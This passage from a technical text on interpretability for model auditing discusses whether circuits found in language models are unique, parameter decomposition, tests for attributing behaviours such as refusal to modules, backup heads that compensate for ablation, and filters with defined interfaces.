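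Removing either circuit while keeping all the other connections reduced accuracy to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. Without the first circuit, the network still contained more than nine tenths of the second, but it failed anyway. An auditor who found only one of the circuits could show that it was enough for the task and that the network failed without it, but would have no sign that the other existed.

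The search looks for any set of connections that works when the rest are off, but the intact model may work differently. Olah (2025) raises a similar concern about replacing parts of a model with simpler approximations. A replacement can give the right output by a different mechanism, just as different sorting algorithms produce the same sorted list.

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) reach a more reassuring conclusion in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They extracted 75 circuits for copying a token from earlier in the text, using five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights and varying only how common the tokens were. The circuits had different connections, but those found with rare tokens also worked on common ones and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of their performance. The same tests did detect a difference in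 small networks trained to follow two separate rules. On this view, many circuits are interchangeable descriptions of one computation, so it matters less which one a researcher finds.

That reply does not cover analysts who choose different settings. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, ran 15,840 combinations of published search methods, ablation methods, measures and other settings on GPT-2 and the task with the names. Each of the 7,561 combinations that produced a circuit yielded a short statement for the technical file that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1% of combinations) placed the behaviour in early layers, and the next most common (28.5%) placed it in late layers. The circuits also behaved differently, so they were not just different descriptions of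 one mechanism.

A third of Mahale's circuits had only ten connections, and many of these may be fragments of a fuller explanation. But size doesn't account for all the disagreement, because statements about location alone still differed 27% of the time among circuits of equal size. Mahale proposes that a provider should file such a statement only if nearly all reasonable analyses agree on it, and the loosest threshold he considered was 80%.

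The evidence from newer models is also mixed. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked three models, each with 1 to 1.7 billion weights, two-step questions such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. For each question, he selected 12 units and replaced their values with those from a simpler question that asked only for the first step, such as naming the country. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then ranked the intermediate answer, such as "France", above the right one. Doing the same with 12 random units never had this effect.

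Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no unit in common could each change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model only slightly favoured the right answer, but in 4 of the 13 where it favoured it more strongly. He chose the cutoff between these cases after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs confirmation. If it holds, modules may be easier to identify for behaviours that a model produces confidently.

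### Splitting the weights into components

Another response is to stop assuming that a module must be a set of whole units, heads or layers. Parameter decomposition writes a network's weights W as a sum of components,

W = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ

and looks for components such that only a few matter for any one input. As *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains, the original method flattened the whole network into components and kept those with the most influence on each input. The version by Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, uses simpler pieces and learns to predict how much each one matters for an input. It was better at recovering the known mechanisms of toy models.

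Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) extended the approach to a small language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They report that the pieces found in attention layers typically span several heads, so an auditor who examined one head at a time might see only part of a mechanism.

The method also uses a stricter form of ablation, which searches for the most damaging combination of supposedly unimportant pieces to remove. In the XOR network, units 1 and 2 give the right answers when both other units are removed. They fail the stricter test, however, because if only unit 4 is removed, unit 3 makes the network answer "yes" when both inputs are 1. Units 3 and 4 pass, because the answers stay right whichever of units 1 and 2 remain. Units 1, 2 and 4 together also pass, so the test reduces the number of explanations but does not always leave just one. *Interpreting Language Model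 Parameters* describes this form of ablation as important for finding the pieces that really affect the output. Nobody has yet shown that parameter decomposition works on a model the size of current commercial ones.

### When a behaviour belongs to a module

An auditor has good grounds to say that a behaviour belongs to a module if three things are true:

- Removing the module removes the behaviour, and removing random parts of the same size does not.
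- Removing the module leaves other behaviours intact.
- No other part produces the behaviour once the module is gone.

Even the comparison with random parts can mislead. In another experiment, Yavuz found 12 units whose removal weakened a model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, while removing 12 random units had almost no effect. The result held for new questions. But replacing the units' values with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing. The values were nearly the same for every question, so setting them to zero disrupted the answer without removing knowledge of any particular city. The researcher studying Tarn should therefore also replace the units' values with those from harmless requests. If the checkpoint still refuses 700 harmful requests, the units probably do not carry the information that a request is harmful.

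The inference can also fail when units serve more than one function. Suppose removing Tarn's units also lowers its score on a chemistry exam from 80% to 45%. The units may then help the checkpoint process chemistry, and it may stop refusing because it can no longer identify what the user wants to make. The auditor could still report that refusal depends on the units, but not that they are a refusal module. Modifying them to change refusals would probably change other behaviour too.

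Other parts of a network can hide a module's role by compensating for it. GPT-2 has heads that supply the right name in the sentence about Mary and John, and backup heads that take over when researchers remove the main ones. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked heads by how much their removal mattered. With the main heads in place, a known backup ranked above another randomly chosen head only 60% of the time, little better than chance. This rose to 94% after the researchers removed the main heads. An auditor who removes one head at a time would probably dismiss the backups as irrelevant.

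Researchers disagree about how much of this is repair. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), some parts already counteract the main ones in the intact model. If a main head adds 5 points to an answer's score and another part responds by subtracting 2, removing the main head stops both effects. The score falls by 3 instead of 5, which looks like repair although no part has taken over the head's work. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found evidence of both repair and this loss of counteraction. It removed ten heads from a larger version of GPT-2, and the rest of the network made up for 0.97 points of the lost score. About half of that, 0.51 points, came from parts that contributed more than before. In either case, the fall in the score understates what the removed heads contributed.

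These problems matter most when a developer says it has deleted a dangerous ability by removing a module. The auditor should test the whole remaining checkpoint for the ability, both before and after some fine-tuning, because other parts may restore it. For the same reason, an auditor should not take the absence of one known circuit as proof that a model lacks an ability.

A finding about a module also needs a more detailed record than one about a service. The auditor should record the checkpoint's hash, because a unit's number identifies it only in files that list the units in the same order. The record should also include the prompts, the removal method and the measure, because Mahale's results show how much these choices affect the answer. After an update, the auditor has to locate the module again, perhaps with a crosscoder, and repeat the removal tests.

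### Modules with an interface

Filters, and retrievers that find documents for a model to read, are much easier to identify because engineers give them an interface. Tarn's filter receives the text of a request and either blocks it or passes it on. Only this decision affects the checkpoint, so an engineer can test the filter alone or replace it with another that accepts the same input. An auditor can also test a retriever alone by sending it queries whose correct documents are known. Filan and colleagues point out that people can understand a modular system by inspecting each part and combining what they learn.

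The parts of a transformer have no clear boundaries between them, because each attention head or block adds its output to a running total that every later part can read. A head tested alone would lack the inputs that earlier parts normally supply, and replacing it could change what every later part receives.

An interface fixes a module's boundary but does not guarantee that a behaviour belongs to that module. Removing Tarn's filter lowers refusals only from 980 to 850, because the checkpoint with its system prompt also refuses 770 of the 900 requests that the filter blocks. Most of Tarn's refusals therefore cannot be attributed to either part alone.
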